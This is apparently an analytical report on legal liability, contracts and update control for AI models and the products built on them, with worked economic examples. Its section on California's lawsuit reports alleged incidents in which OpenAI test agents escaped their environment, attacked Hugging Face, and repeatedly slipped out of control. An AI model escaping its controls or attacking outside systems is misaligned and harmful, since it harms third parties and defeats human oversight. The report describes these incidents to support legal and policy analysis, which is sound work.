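On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists high costs and potential liabilities from litigation as causes. The app was expensive to run, and by August the company was losing $8–9 million a month. Lawsuits therefore contributed to the failure but were not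 its only cause.

Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. Disney's opening offer was $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology. In bankruptcy, injured people are normally paid after creditors who hold security over the company's assets, and share what remains with the other creditors.

Bankruptcy also makes it harder to bring a claim. The filing automatically freezes most lawsuits against the company. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, reports that the company asked the court to restate that the freeze applies worldwide. It proposed to tell its current and past users about the case mainly through its blog and app, because even emailing them all would cost too much. An injured user who had deleted the app might never learn of the case.

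The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says it is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. A buyer may then get the app without taking on the old lawsuits. The notice set the auction for 1 December and the court's hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December. A group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), but that would help future users more than people already hurt.

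The freeze ordinarily protects only the bankrupt company, so a family with a good claim against a solvent supplier can still pursue it. This is why the claim against Google mattered. If American law had held only the app's maker liable, a family that hadn't settled by October could have sought compensation only through the bankruptcy.

Character.AI's later cost-cutting may have removed even that option for some people. Its chief executive said the company had stopped developing its own foundation models and instead trained open-weight ones further, according to the news site 404 Media, which Bot Mutiny cites. The developer of an open-weight model has usually published it for everyone and had no part in the app. Someone harmed by a newer version of Character.AI might therefore have no supplier in Google's position to sue, only a developer with a strong defence under section 5.

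### California's case against OpenAI

A state can sue a model supplier even if no app has injured anyone. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The case arose when experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days. It calls the attack foreseeable because OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly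 disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The case is at its first stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

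In this case, California relies on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets the state stop conduct that endangers the community. The component-parts rule plays no role because California isn't bringing a product liability claim and no integrator stood between OpenAI and Hugging Face. A supplier could lose on these grounds even if every model it sold to customers was sound.

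California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the violations and return money it improperly obtained. The state also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting a violation for every customer who relied on a misleading safety statement could make the total far larger.

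The evidence may matter more than the penalties to integrators and the people their products injure. An order about OpenAI's testing wouldn't compensate the child in the clinic case, but documents showing what a supplier knew about its models could help later plaintiffs prove carelessness. The claim about misleading statements also gives suppliers a reason not to promise app makers more safety than they can show.

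Florida has sued OpenAI on broader grounds. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, the state filed ten claims in June 2026, two of them for product liability and two for negligence, and named the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The case concerns ChatGPT, for which OpenAI is both supplier and integrator. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would make it easier to argue that the model inside another company's app is one too, but the court would not need to decide when OpenAI is liable for such an app.

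### What legislators have changed or proposed

Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither the supplier nor the carmaker in the lorry crash could therefore use the defence that the software acted autonomously when it failed to brake.

AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that another party was at fault. The model supplier in the clinic case could therefore blame the software firm for leaving out the unit. The law also doesn't mention the component-parts rule, so that rule is unchanged.

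The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that the federal SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would not create liability rules, and manufacturers who complied with it could still be sued. States would continue to handle claims over driving software. The firm says the carmaker, the company that provided the driving system and a remote operator could all be at fault in a crash involving a Level 4 vehicle.

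Two Senate bills deal with AI more directly. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers for defective design and inadequate warnings. A company that deployed someone else's system would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would largely settle whether a model is a product, but the software firm in the clinic case might still dispute whether it was a developer or a deployer.

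The RISE Act, which Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many claims when a qualified professional uses their AI to serve a client or patient. In return, a developer would have to publish details of how its model works and where it fails, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. If the model supplier in the clinic case had published adequate documents, it might escape liability because a nurse had used the app. The child's family would then have to rely more on a claim against the clinic.

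Neither bill has become law and, like the SELF DRIVE Act, both will lapse with this Congress unless it passes them first.

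## What contracts shift, and what incentives they leave

Suppose the family in the clinic case wins $3 million from the software firm. The firm's contract with the model supplier largely determines whether it can pass any of that cost on to the supplier. If the supplier gave an indemnity against such claims, it has to cover the loss. A liability cap limits how much the firm can recover. A warranty promises that the model has certain qualities, and the firm has a claim if it lacks them. An insurance clause requires a company to hold cover so that it can pay claims. A use restriction forbids certain uses of the model, and a firm that ignores one may have to indemnify the supplier.

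None of these terms binds the child, who never agreed to them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) points out that a contract can divide a loss between the provider and the deployer but can't allocate it to the person harmed. The terms still affect the family indirectly, because they influence which company can afford to pay and which had a reason to be careful beforehand.

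### What model suppliers cover

Two large suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI, promise in their standard terms for business customers to cover claims that their services infringe somebody's intellectual property, such as a copyright. Neither promises to cover claims that an answer injured somebody. This is the most important similarity between Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement. The OpenAI column also draws on the company's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November.

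| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the supplier covers | Intellectual property claims over paid use, including training data and outputs | Intellectual property claims over the service and its outputs |
| What can remove that cover | Changing an output, or combining it with other technology | The same, and ignoring the supplier's filters or safety features; test versions have no cover |
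| Claims the customer covers | Those related to its inputs, or to uses that break the supplier's rules | Those related to its app or content, or to uses that break the agreement |
| Promise about quality | None; the service comes "as is" | The service will match its documentation in all material respects |
| Cap on most other claims | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
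| Who checks the outputs | The customer, which must also decide when a human should review them | The customer |

Even the copyright promise is limited. Neither supplier covers a claim to the extent that it arises from combining the model with other software, which building an app usually involves.

The customer's own promise to indemnify the supplier could cost it far more. OpenAI's customers agree to indemnify it against any claim related to their apps. If the child's family sued a supplier with this clause and won, the supplier could try to make the software firm pay. Anthropic's clause is narrower and doesn't apply to the extent that Anthropic broke the law or the contract. But it covers claims related to the customer's inputs, and the weight without a unit was an input, so a supplier using that clause could at least argue that the firm should pay.

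In both contracts the cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so the customer's indemnity has no upper limit, while most of its claims against the supplier are capped. If the software firm had paid the supplier $60,000 over the previous year, it could ordinarily recover at most $60,000 of its $3 million, or 2%, for a breach of contract. It might recover less, because both suppliers also exclude indirect losses, and the supplier could argue that the firm's payment to the family was one. The caps apply only as far as the law permits, and under OpenAI's agreement the firm could escape the cap by proving gross negligence. OpenAI's warranty would help only if its documentation had described how the model handles a missing unit.

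OpenAI also tells customers that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. It still sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare, but users must verify its answers and not rely "primarily or solely" on them when making decisions about a patient. A firm that built a dosing app on such terms would be in a weak position in any dispute with its supplier. OpenAI similarly makes users responsible for what agents do on their behalf and for giving those agents enough oversight.

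Google Cloud also tells customers that it will cover intellectual property claims over its training data and its models' outputs. It lists a navigation assistant for cars among the covered services. This indemnity would cover a carmaker if the assistant repeated copyrighted text, but not if it distracted a driver. Google's terms for American government buyers, which the reseller Carahsoft publishes, prohibit "High Risk Activities". They also require the customer to indemnify the company for breaches of Google's use restrictions, unless the law forbids the customer from agreeing to that.

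Suppliers have a reasonable case for covering copyright claims but not injuries. The supplier chose the training data, which its customers can't inspect, whereas the danger of a wrong answer depends heavily on the app. A supplier that covered every injury would have to investigate thousands of apps or charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones. However, this doesn't justify excluding injuries caused by something only the supplier controlled. In the clinic case, the supplier replaced the model without telling anyone, and the software firm couldn't have prevented that, just as it couldn't have checked the training data.

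### Parts contracts and software licences

Carmakers are used to suppliers accepting liability for their parts. Lawyers at Akin Gump wrote in Claims Journal in 2018 that in a typical contract for a physical part such as an airbag, the supplier indemnifies the carmaker against any loss arising directly or indirectly from the part's use or sale. The supplier must also carry insurance, typically at least $1 million per person and per accident. Software companies, by contrast, usually license their products "as is" and disclaim or cap their liability, often in proportion to what the customer pays.

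The supplier in the lorry crash might have to reimburse the carmaker for everything under the parts contract, even though the carmaker chose the camera's position. Under the software licence, the carmaker might recover almost nothing, even though the supplier wrote the update. The Akin Gump lawyers expected the two industries to compromise. They thought carmakers might have to accept liability caps or lower insurance requirements, partly because a car can contain software from several suppliers and it may be hard to prove whose failed. Software companies could not expect a carmaker to accept software "as is" when a failure could kill somebody.

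The terms of driving-software licences are mostly private, so it is hard to tell how far this has happened. In Europe, strict liability for software makes the question more urgent. Eustacchio (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, advises companies in Austria to draft indemnities, caps and insurance clauses that account for how large claims over automated driving could be. He singles out white-label products, for which the brand owner needs to negotiate in advance a right to recover money from the developer.

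### Tesla's attempts to license its system

Tesla may have failed to find a customer for its driving system partly because of a dispute over such terms. According to Electrek's *Elon Musk admits other automakers don't want to license Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'*, Musk first mentioned preliminary talks with other carmakers in early 2021. In June 2023 he wrote that Tesla was happy to license its technology, and in April 2024 he said there was a good chance of a deal with one major carmaker that year, but no deal followed. Ford may have been that carmaker. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that "Waymo is better" when the company publicly rejected the idea in 2025.

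Later that year Musk conceded that other carmakers "don't want it". He wrote that when they got in touch, they talked about a tiny programme five years away, with "unworkable requirements for Tesla", which he didn't specify.

Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, thinks carmakers wanted Tesla to indemnify them against crashes and that Tesla probably refused. He gives no source, and his article contains another plausible explanation. Established carmakers generally set requirements for a system and test it against them before release. Tesla gives supervised software to its customers and uses their driving to validate it, so the carmakers' testing requirements alone might have seemed unworkable to Musk. The talks could also have failed over timing or money, and Farley's remark suggests Ford preferred another company's technology.

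If Lambert is right, carmakers were asking for roughly what they ask of an airbag maker. Tesla would still have had some reason to refuse, because it would have been paying for crashes in cars whose brakes, cameras and driver monitoring another company had chosen.

### Which division of the loss produces the most care

Contracts also influence how careful each company is before anyone gets hurt. Economists usually study this by comparing what a precaution costs a company with the part of the accident loss it saves that company. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) credits Steven Shavell's 1980 work with the basic results on how strict liability and negligence affect precautions.

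A hypothetical driving system would cause an average of £100,000 in accident losses a year. The supplier can spend £30,000 on testing its software with different cameras, which cuts the expected loss by £50,000. The integrator can spend £25,000 on track tests with the finished car, which cuts it by £40,000. Doing both cuts it by £90,000.

| Who takes care | Spending on care | Expected loss left | Total cost |
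|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Integrator only | 25 | 60 | 85 |
| Supplier only | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Both companies | 55 | 10 | 65 |

The best result is for both companies to take care, but neither does if their contract splits every loss equally. The supplier's precaution costs 30 and cuts the loss by 50, but only 25 of that saving goes to the supplier. The integrator's precaution costs 25 and saves the integrator only 20. With neither precaution taken, each company pays 50.

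Both would be better off if both took care. The supplier would pay 35, counting its half of the remaining loss, and the integrator 30. But each would be tempted to stop taking care. If the supplier stopped while the integrator continued, the supplier would pay half of a loss of 60, which is 30 instead of 35.

A different percentage wouldn't solve the problem. The supplier's precaution pays for itself only if the supplier bears at least 60% of the loss, and the integrator's only if the integrator bears at least 62.5%, which together exceed the whole loss. Bengt Holmström proved more generally in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that if people share the result of their joint work and the shares depend only on that result, no division of the whole gives every member the right incentive. One remedy is to make the companies together pay more than the loss. If a court made one company compensate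 the injured people in full and a regulator fined the other the same amount, both would find their precautions worthwhile.

Neither standard contract leads both companies to take precautions. An airbag-style indemnity puts the whole loss on the supplier, so only the supplier takes care and the total cost is 80. An "as is" licence puts the loss on the integrator, and the total is 85. On these numbers the supplier is the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent harm most cheaply, because it spends 60p for each £1 of loss it prevents and the integrator spends 62.5p. Darapaneni and colleagues discuss this principle along with Shavell's later work. The principle works well when one precaution makes the other unnecessary, but here both are worth taking, so making only the cheaper avoider pay costs 15 more than the best result.

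A negligence standard can restore both precautions because it makes payment depend on what each company did. Under this standard, a court treats a company as careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, and both companies' precautions meet that test. If only one company is careless, it pays the whole loss. With a careful partner, the supplier therefore chooses between spending 30 on care and paying 60, and the integrator between spending 25 and paying 50. With a careless partner, a company pays half of 100 if it is careless too, but only for its own precaution if it takes care. So both companies take care, whatever they expect the other to do.

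Under ordinary negligence law, the injured people would then bear the last 10, because nobody was careless. The law can avoid that by keeping the companies strictly liable to the injured people and using carelessness only to divide the bill between the companies. If two careful companies split the last 10 equally, the supplier's total is 35 and the integrator's is 30, still much less than carelessness would cost them.

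A contract could require each company to indemnify the other for losses that result from its own failure to run an agreed test. Before the lorry crash, the supplier might have agreed to test the update with the carmaker's actual camera position, and the carmaker to test with a stopped lorry in low sun. This would work better than an indemnity for "any loss" because neither company could take shortcuts and rely on the other to pay for the resulting losses.

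### When the supplier can't pay

The negligence standard stops giving a company enough reason to take care if the company can't pay what it owes. For example, the supplier might be a start-up that could pay only 40% of any award before going bankrupt. If it were careless while the integrator was careful, it would owe 60 but pay 24. Taking care costs 30, so it saves money by being careless. Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), named after the legal term for a defendant too poor for a judgment to have much effect.

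Making the supplier strictly liable for everything would not help. Its precaution cuts the loss by 50, but the supplier saves only 40% of that, or 20. So if a carmaker demands a full indemnity from a small start-up, the indemnity may not cover a serious crash or make one less likely.

The integrator might pay the supplier to take care. If the integrator has to pay the injured people whatever the supplier can't, it will pay 36 when the supplier is careless. If both companies are careful and the integrator bears all of the remaining loss, it will pay only 10, so it should be willing to pay up to 26 for the supplier's precaution. The supplier needs at least 6, because it would spend 30 instead of the 24 it would otherwise expect to pay. Any price between 6 and 26 leaves both companies better off, provided the integrator can confirm that the supplier did the tests.

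Insurance makes it more likely that the injured people get paid. But it can make suppliers less careful if the insurer charges them all the same premium, because a supplier then saves 30 by skipping its tests and the insurer pays for the extra crashes. An insurer can restore the incentive to test by inspecting each supplier's tests and charging careful companies less. The cover also has to be large enough to pay for the losses. The $1 million minimum in the 2018 contract is less than 1% of the $129 million at which the Florida jury valued the losses in *Benavides*.

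A liability cap has a similar effect on a rich supplier. If the software firm can recover only 2% of what it pays the child's family, its claims give the supplier almost no reason to warn customers before replacing a model. The family's own claim against the supplier may still give it a reason, since the cap doesn't bind the family. The cap is therefore more troubling in the United States, where the supplier of a general model may have a strong defence against the family, than in the EU, where the family can sue the maker of a defective component directly.

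Like the supplier's indemnity, the customer's can fail because the company that gave it can't pay in full. A model supplier that passes injury claims to an app maker faces this risk, which became harder to ignore when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026. The supplier therefore has good reason to find out how risky a customer's app is before accepting that customer, whatever the contract provides.

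### Bargaining over revenue and effort

So far the example has taken the companies' shares as given. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) examines how a supplier (the "generalist") and an integrator (the "specialist") might bargain over them. In the model, the two companies first agree how to divide the revenue. The supplier then pays to bring its technology to a certain level of performance, and the integrator decides whether to pay to improve it for its own field. Better performance brings in more revenue. Both companies know each other's costs, and neither earns anything if they can't agree.

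In one illustration, the companies agree that the supplier will get 80% of the revenue. The supplier brings performance to 21 and the integrator raises it to 25. If the revenue is also 25, the supplier gets 20 and the integrator gets 5, before costs.

Even a supplier that could dictate the revenue split might not take everything, because a larger share gives the integrator more reason to improve the product. If doubling the size of an improvement quadruples its cost, and the same improvement costs the supplier twice as much as the integrator, the supplier profits most by taking two-thirds of the revenue. If the improvement costs the supplier no more than the integrator, the supplier profits most by taking all the revenue.

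Laufer and colleagues find that every integrator will be a contributor, a free-rider or an abstainer. Contributors improve the model before selling it. Free-riders sell it unchanged, because they can already make a profit and further work would cost them more than it earned. Abstainers don't use it at all.

The model covers performance rather than accidents, so it can't be used to decide who should pay for an injury. But it suggests one reason a company that builds a thin app on someone else's AI might do little testing. If the supplier takes most of the revenue, another month of work may cost the app maker more than it would earn back. This weak incentive may harm safety more than performance, since customers notice a slow app more readily than an untested one.

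### How a weak safety rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds to the game a regulator and a second quality, safety. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the supplier's model, the integrator's product or both. Customers pay more for a safer product, so the companies would invest something in safety even without a rule.

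In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters, each unit of it earns one unit of revenue, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. With no regulation and equal shares of the revenue, the supplier brings safety to 0.25 and the integrator raises it to 0.50. The regulator then requires the finished product to reach 0.49 but sets no minimum for the supplier. The product already exceeds that requirement, but the supplier now knows that the integrator must meet it to sell the product at all, so the supplier stops investing and leaves the integrator to add all the safety.

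| Rule | Supplier's safety level | Finished product's safety | Supplier's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the product only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.50 for the model and 1.00 for the product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The fall in safety is small in this case but can be much larger. By the same formulas, a minimum of 0.38 would lower the product's safety to 0.38. If the supplier took 80% of the revenue, a minimum of 0.31 would be enough to lower it from 0.50 to 0.31.

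Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule will backfire whenever both companies get part of the revenue and their costs rise in this way. A minimum at or above the safety level the companies would have chosen anyway can't backfire. The researchers also solved nearly 50,000 versions of a game in which the companies choose both safety and performance, and found that rules could also backfire there when the minimum was slightly too low and fell mainly on the integrator. In an example with three integrators in different fields, regulating only the integrators made two of the three products less safe.

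The last row of the table shows the more hopeful result, in which suitable regulatory minimums for both companies make the product safer and increase both companies' earnings. The companies couldn't have achieved this with a promise, because once the supplier had invested, the integrator would have gained by doing less than it promised. The example with equal shares involved a similar temptation to back out. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

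The EU's AI Act resembles the second row in some respects. The provider of a high-risk app must meet safety requirements, while the supplier of an ordinary foundation model mainly has to document it. If the technical standards for apps are weak, suppliers might leave more of the safety work to app makers. The effect may not be strong, because a supplier with many customers would lose revenue from unregulated uses if it made its model less safe. It may also care about its reputation or lawsuits, which the game leaves out. Laufer and colleagues also treat safety as a single number that a regulator can measure and enforce, which nobody can yet do for a general model. They have no data from real companies, so they show only that a weak rule could backfire.

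Liability for the person who uses the AI can also have unexpected effects. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) describes a game between an AI company and a doctor who may be liable for relying on a tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients. As the doctor's liability rises, the doctor can go from overusing the tool to underusing it and then back to overusing it, because the company redesigns its model in response. In the clinic case, making nurses more liable for trusting the app wouldn't necessarily make them rely on it less.

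### Bargaining power and hidden care

In the example with expected losses of 100, even a supplier powerful enough to push the whole loss onto the integrator does better by taking care and charging for it, provided the integrator can see what it is buying. An integrator that bears every loss pays 85 in total when only it is careful. If the supplier also takes care, that total falls to 35 before any payment to the supplier. The integrator should therefore be willing to pay up to 50 for a precaution that costs the supplier 30. Bargaining power determines who keeps the gain of 20, but both companies take care either way.

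The bargain fails when the integrator can't tell whether the supplier has taken care. The clinic's software firm can't watch the supplier test a new model, so it has little reason to pay extra for a promise of better testing. It also can't negotiate, because a supplier that offers thousands of customers the same terms won't rewrite them for one dosing app, even if both sides would gain. Laufer and colleagues avoid much of this problem by assuming that each company knows the other's costs. A real supplier could claim that a test would cost 60 when it would cost 30, and the customer might have no way to disprove it.

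Courts have the same difficulty. Suppose the integrator is careful and injured people can prove the supplier's carelessness only half the time. A careless supplier would then pay half of 60 on average, or 30, which is also what its precaution costs. If proof were any less likely, carelessness would be cheaper. The threshold is also one half for the integrator, which would pay half of 50 on average if it were careless and has a precaution that costs 25. Rules that make companies disclose evidence can therefore affect safety as well as compensation.

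Better information can also improve the contract. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* traces this idea to a 1979 paper by Holmström, who showed that payments should depend on any measurement that adds information about effort nobody can observe directly. A carmaker might base part of its supplier's pay on how often a new version of the software misses obstacles in old recordings from customers' cars. The supplier would have to trust the carmaker to choose those recordings fairly, and might tune the software to do well on them without making it safer elsewhere. An app maker could run a similar test on each new version of a model, but standard terms would not let it tie the supplier's fee to the result.

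## Who controls updates and recalls

Companies may negotiate a licence once, but the software it covers can change every few weeks. In both invented accidents, one company sold the product and another wrote the update that made it dangerous. Either company may be responsible for deciding whether an update is safe to release and for undoing it if it isn't, or the two may have to act together.

### From the supplier's build to the customer's car

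The update in the lorry crash would have begun as a "build", a numbered version of the supplier's software. The supplier's engineers would replay recordings of earlier drives through it, compare its decisions with the old version's, run it in simulated traffic and then try it in test cars. They would send it to the carmaker with notes on what had changed. The wording of those notes matters because the carmaker's testers would learn much less from "fewer false alarms under bridges" than from "relies more on the cameras".

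The carmaker would then combine the build with its own software for the brakes, steering and dashboard. It would run the combined software on the car's real computer in a laboratory, then in a car on a track and on public roads.

In countries that use type approval, the carmaker also has to check whether the update affects the car's approval. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) covers any car that permits software updates, whatever its level of automation. It requires the carmaker to have procedures for identifying which other systems depend on the one it is changing, identifying which cars should receive the update, and confirming that the update is compatible with those cars' hardware and software. The carmaker in the lorry crash presumably had such procedures, but it didn't consider the camera's height when checking compatibility.

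An authority checks the manufacturer's update procedures before it approves the vehicle. According to Intecs Solutions (2021), the manufacturer documents its update management system and declares that it complies, and the authority then issues a certificate valid for at most three years. The certificate shows that the company has a sound way of handling updates in general, not that anyone outside the company has tested a particular update. The nearest industry standard is ISO 24089, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

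The manufacturer also gives an identification number to the software that matters for approval. The software company itemis explains that the manufacturer must always be able to show which versions a number covers, and must assess every update, including those a workshop installs by cable. One update to the driving software may affect several approvals, such as those for steering and automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a proposed reading of the rules under which each approval assessed in the process needs its own number, unless the manufacturer doesn't plan to update that system.

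The carmaker then usually releases the update in stages, first to employees' cars, then to a small share of customers and finally to everyone else, while watching for problems. Some owners put off installing updates, so cars of the same model can run different versions for weeks.

Regulation 156 requires a car to return to its previous version, or to a safe state, if an installation fails or stops halfway. That doesn't help when an update installs correctly but makes the car fail to respond to a lorry. To undo such an update, the carmaker must have kept the old version ready to send, and somebody has to decide quickly that the new one is worse. Rolling back the lorry update would also bring back the false braking under bridges, which could cause crashes too.

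### Fast release and gated release

A company that controls both the software and the cars can release and withdraw an update quickly. In October 2021 Tesla sent version 10.3 of its supervised driving software to about 11,700 cars. Drivers reported false collision warnings, and some cars braked unexpectedly. Tesla started reverting cars to the previous version the next day, soon sent out a repaired version, and filed its recall report later that week.

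An AI supplier could send updates straight to customers' cars if its licence allowed it. More often, the carmaker releases updates only after finishing its own tests. Direct release spreads both fixes and new faults quickly, while waiting for the carmaker's tests delays both.

Suppose 200,000 cars run software with a known flaw that causes two crashes per million car-days, or 0.4 a day across the fleet. The supplier has an update that removes the flaw but has a one in five chance of containing a new fault. If every car had the new fault, it would cause 2 crashes a day, and the companies would need 10 days to notice it and roll back the update. The carmaker's tests would take 30 days and would certainly find any new fault.

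If the supplier releases a sound update to every car at once, these flaws cause no crashes over the next 30 days. If the update is faulty, there are 20 crashes in the first 10 days and another 8 in the remaining 20 days, when the cars are back on the old software. The average is one-fifth of 28, or 5.6 crashes. If the carmaker tests first, every car keeps the old flaw for 30 days, causing 12 crashes.

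The answer changes if the new fault is more dangerous. The table also includes a staged release, in which a tenth of the cars receive the update 10 days before the rest.

| Method of release | Average crashes in 30 days if the new fault would cause 2 a day | Average if it would cause 10 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier releases to every car at once | 5.6 | 21.6 |
| Carmaker tests for 30 days first | 12 | 12 |
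| A tenth of the cars for 10 days, then the rest | 5.6 | 7.2 |

The staged release does well in both columns, but only if the companies notice the fault during the trial. With the milder fault, the 20,000 trial cars would have 2 crashes on average in 10 days, with a 13% chance of none. Engineers therefore have to watch for something more common than crashes, such as late braking.

The example also favours the carmaker, because real tests miss things. In the lorry crash, the carmaker had tested the update first, but not with a stopped lorry in low sun, so its customers waited longer for the update and were still not protected.

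A licence can divide control between the two companies. Switching a feature off is usually less risky than changing how a car drives, so the companies could agree that either may disable the feature alone but that both must approve a change. The supplier might then switch the feature off for a fault that turns out to be minor, leaving the carmaker to deal with annoyed customers. That risk seems worth accepting if people's lives are at stake, though a carmaker would probably want some compensation for false alarms.

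### Approving significant changes

Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer itself judges whether an update affects what the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority, which may extend the approval or require more tests. If it doesn't, the manufacturer records its reasons and releases the update.

This works well for clearly defined changes, such as raising the top speed of a motorway system. It is harder to apply to learned software, because retraining can alter thousands of small decisions without adding a feature. The carmaker in the lorry crash might have recorded the update as a minor adjustment to reduce false braking. An authority could reasonably reply that detecting obstacles was central to what it had approved.

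The European Commission's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also require an identification number for the driving software. Under them, two cars belong to the same type only if they don't differ in features that significantly affect how the driving system performs. A lower camera could be such a difference. A supplier that has shown an update to be safe in one model may therefore have to show it again for the next, which is justified despite the inconvenience.

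Regulation 185, the new UN regulation on automated driving, will add to these duties when it takes effect. Sandhu and colleagues note that manufacturers must maintain processes for software updates, and that the rules assume the software won't change its driving in real time by learning in the car. Changes in driving behaviour should therefore arrive in releases that somebody can test. But governments haven't settled how large a change must be before an approval has to be reviewed. GlobalAutoRegs lists "system updates and thresholds" among the matters they have left for the next phase of work.

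Suppliers may also get a more direct role. In May 2026 the UN group responsible for Regulation 156 set up a smaller group to develop approvals for components and separate technical units, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If driving systems could be approved separately from cars, as Britain has suggested, a supplier's approval might also cover how it handles updates. The associations of carmakers and parts makers have raised the related question of what happens to a company's other certificates if an authority challenges one. A supplier with many customers would want to know this before relying on a single certificate.

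### Switching a driving system off remotely

Regulation 185 also requires remote termination, a way to disable an automated driving system from a distance. According to Sandhu and colleagues, the car must then prevent anyone from reactivating the system until authorisation is restored. This remedy is blunt, but the carmaker can use it before anyone understands the fault. After the first lorry crash, it could disable the motorway system in every affected car while the supplier looked for the cause.

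Somebody still has to decide when to disable the system. If each of 200,000 cars used it for an hour a day, on average more than 8,000 would be driving themselves at any moment. Disabling it in all of them at once would require thousands of drivers to take over at the same time, and some would be slow to respond. A British paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises lists remote termination among the events that can make a car bring itself to a safe stop. Where the danger isn't immediate, it would be better to wait until each journey ends.

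The regulation is less clear about other remote functions. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* describes a proposal whose submitter counted 19 references to remote functions in the text, with only remote termination defined. For licensed software, the main gap is that the manufacturer must ensure that termination works but may depend on the supplier's code to carry it out and on the supplier's engineers to say when the system is safe to restore.

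### Approving a class of changes in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes another approach to medical devices. Since 2022, Congress has allowed it to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The company describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass, and the benefits and risks of each. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024.

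If the dosing app were a medical device, the software firm could plan for newer versions of its foundation model. It might promise to run 2,000 test cases on each version, 200 of them with a missing unit, and to keep the old version unless the app asked for the unit in all 200. That would very probably have caught the new model guessing kilograms. Passing all 200 would not prove that the app always asks, because the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

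But the plan would be useless if the supplier could replace the model under the same name, because nurses would be using the new version before the firm had tested it. The firm would need a version that stays fixed until it chooses to switch. The FDA might also refuse to let a plan cover a completely new model, since it expects companies to specify their changes closely enough to verify them. If a plan covered everything the supplier might do, the supplier's changes would get almost no review.

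The Netherlands proposed a related approach for cars in October 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that authorities would assess a manufacturer's whole system for managing AI, including its data, testing, change control and monitoring. The manufacturer could then update a model without seeking a new approval each time. This would be faster than case-by-case review but looser than an FDA plan, in which the company commits to particular changes and tests.

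### Acting after release

In the United States, carmakers can send out driving updates without asking NHTSA first, and the industry wants to keep it that way. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and autonomous vehicle developers, told NHTSA that reviewing safety cases before deployment would amount to type approval, which it said the agency had neither the legal power nor the technical infrastructure to carry out. It also argued that heavy documentation can freeze specifications and slow improvements, and that small changes to a system's operating conditions shouldn't require full recertification.

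The worked example supports part of this argument, because each day of review keeps cars with a known flaw on the road. But acting afterwards works only if the company that sees a problem understands it and reports it. The Alliance also told NHTSA that carmakers may have limited visibility into their more distant suppliers. That admission is awkward because the industry wants to keep certifying its own products.

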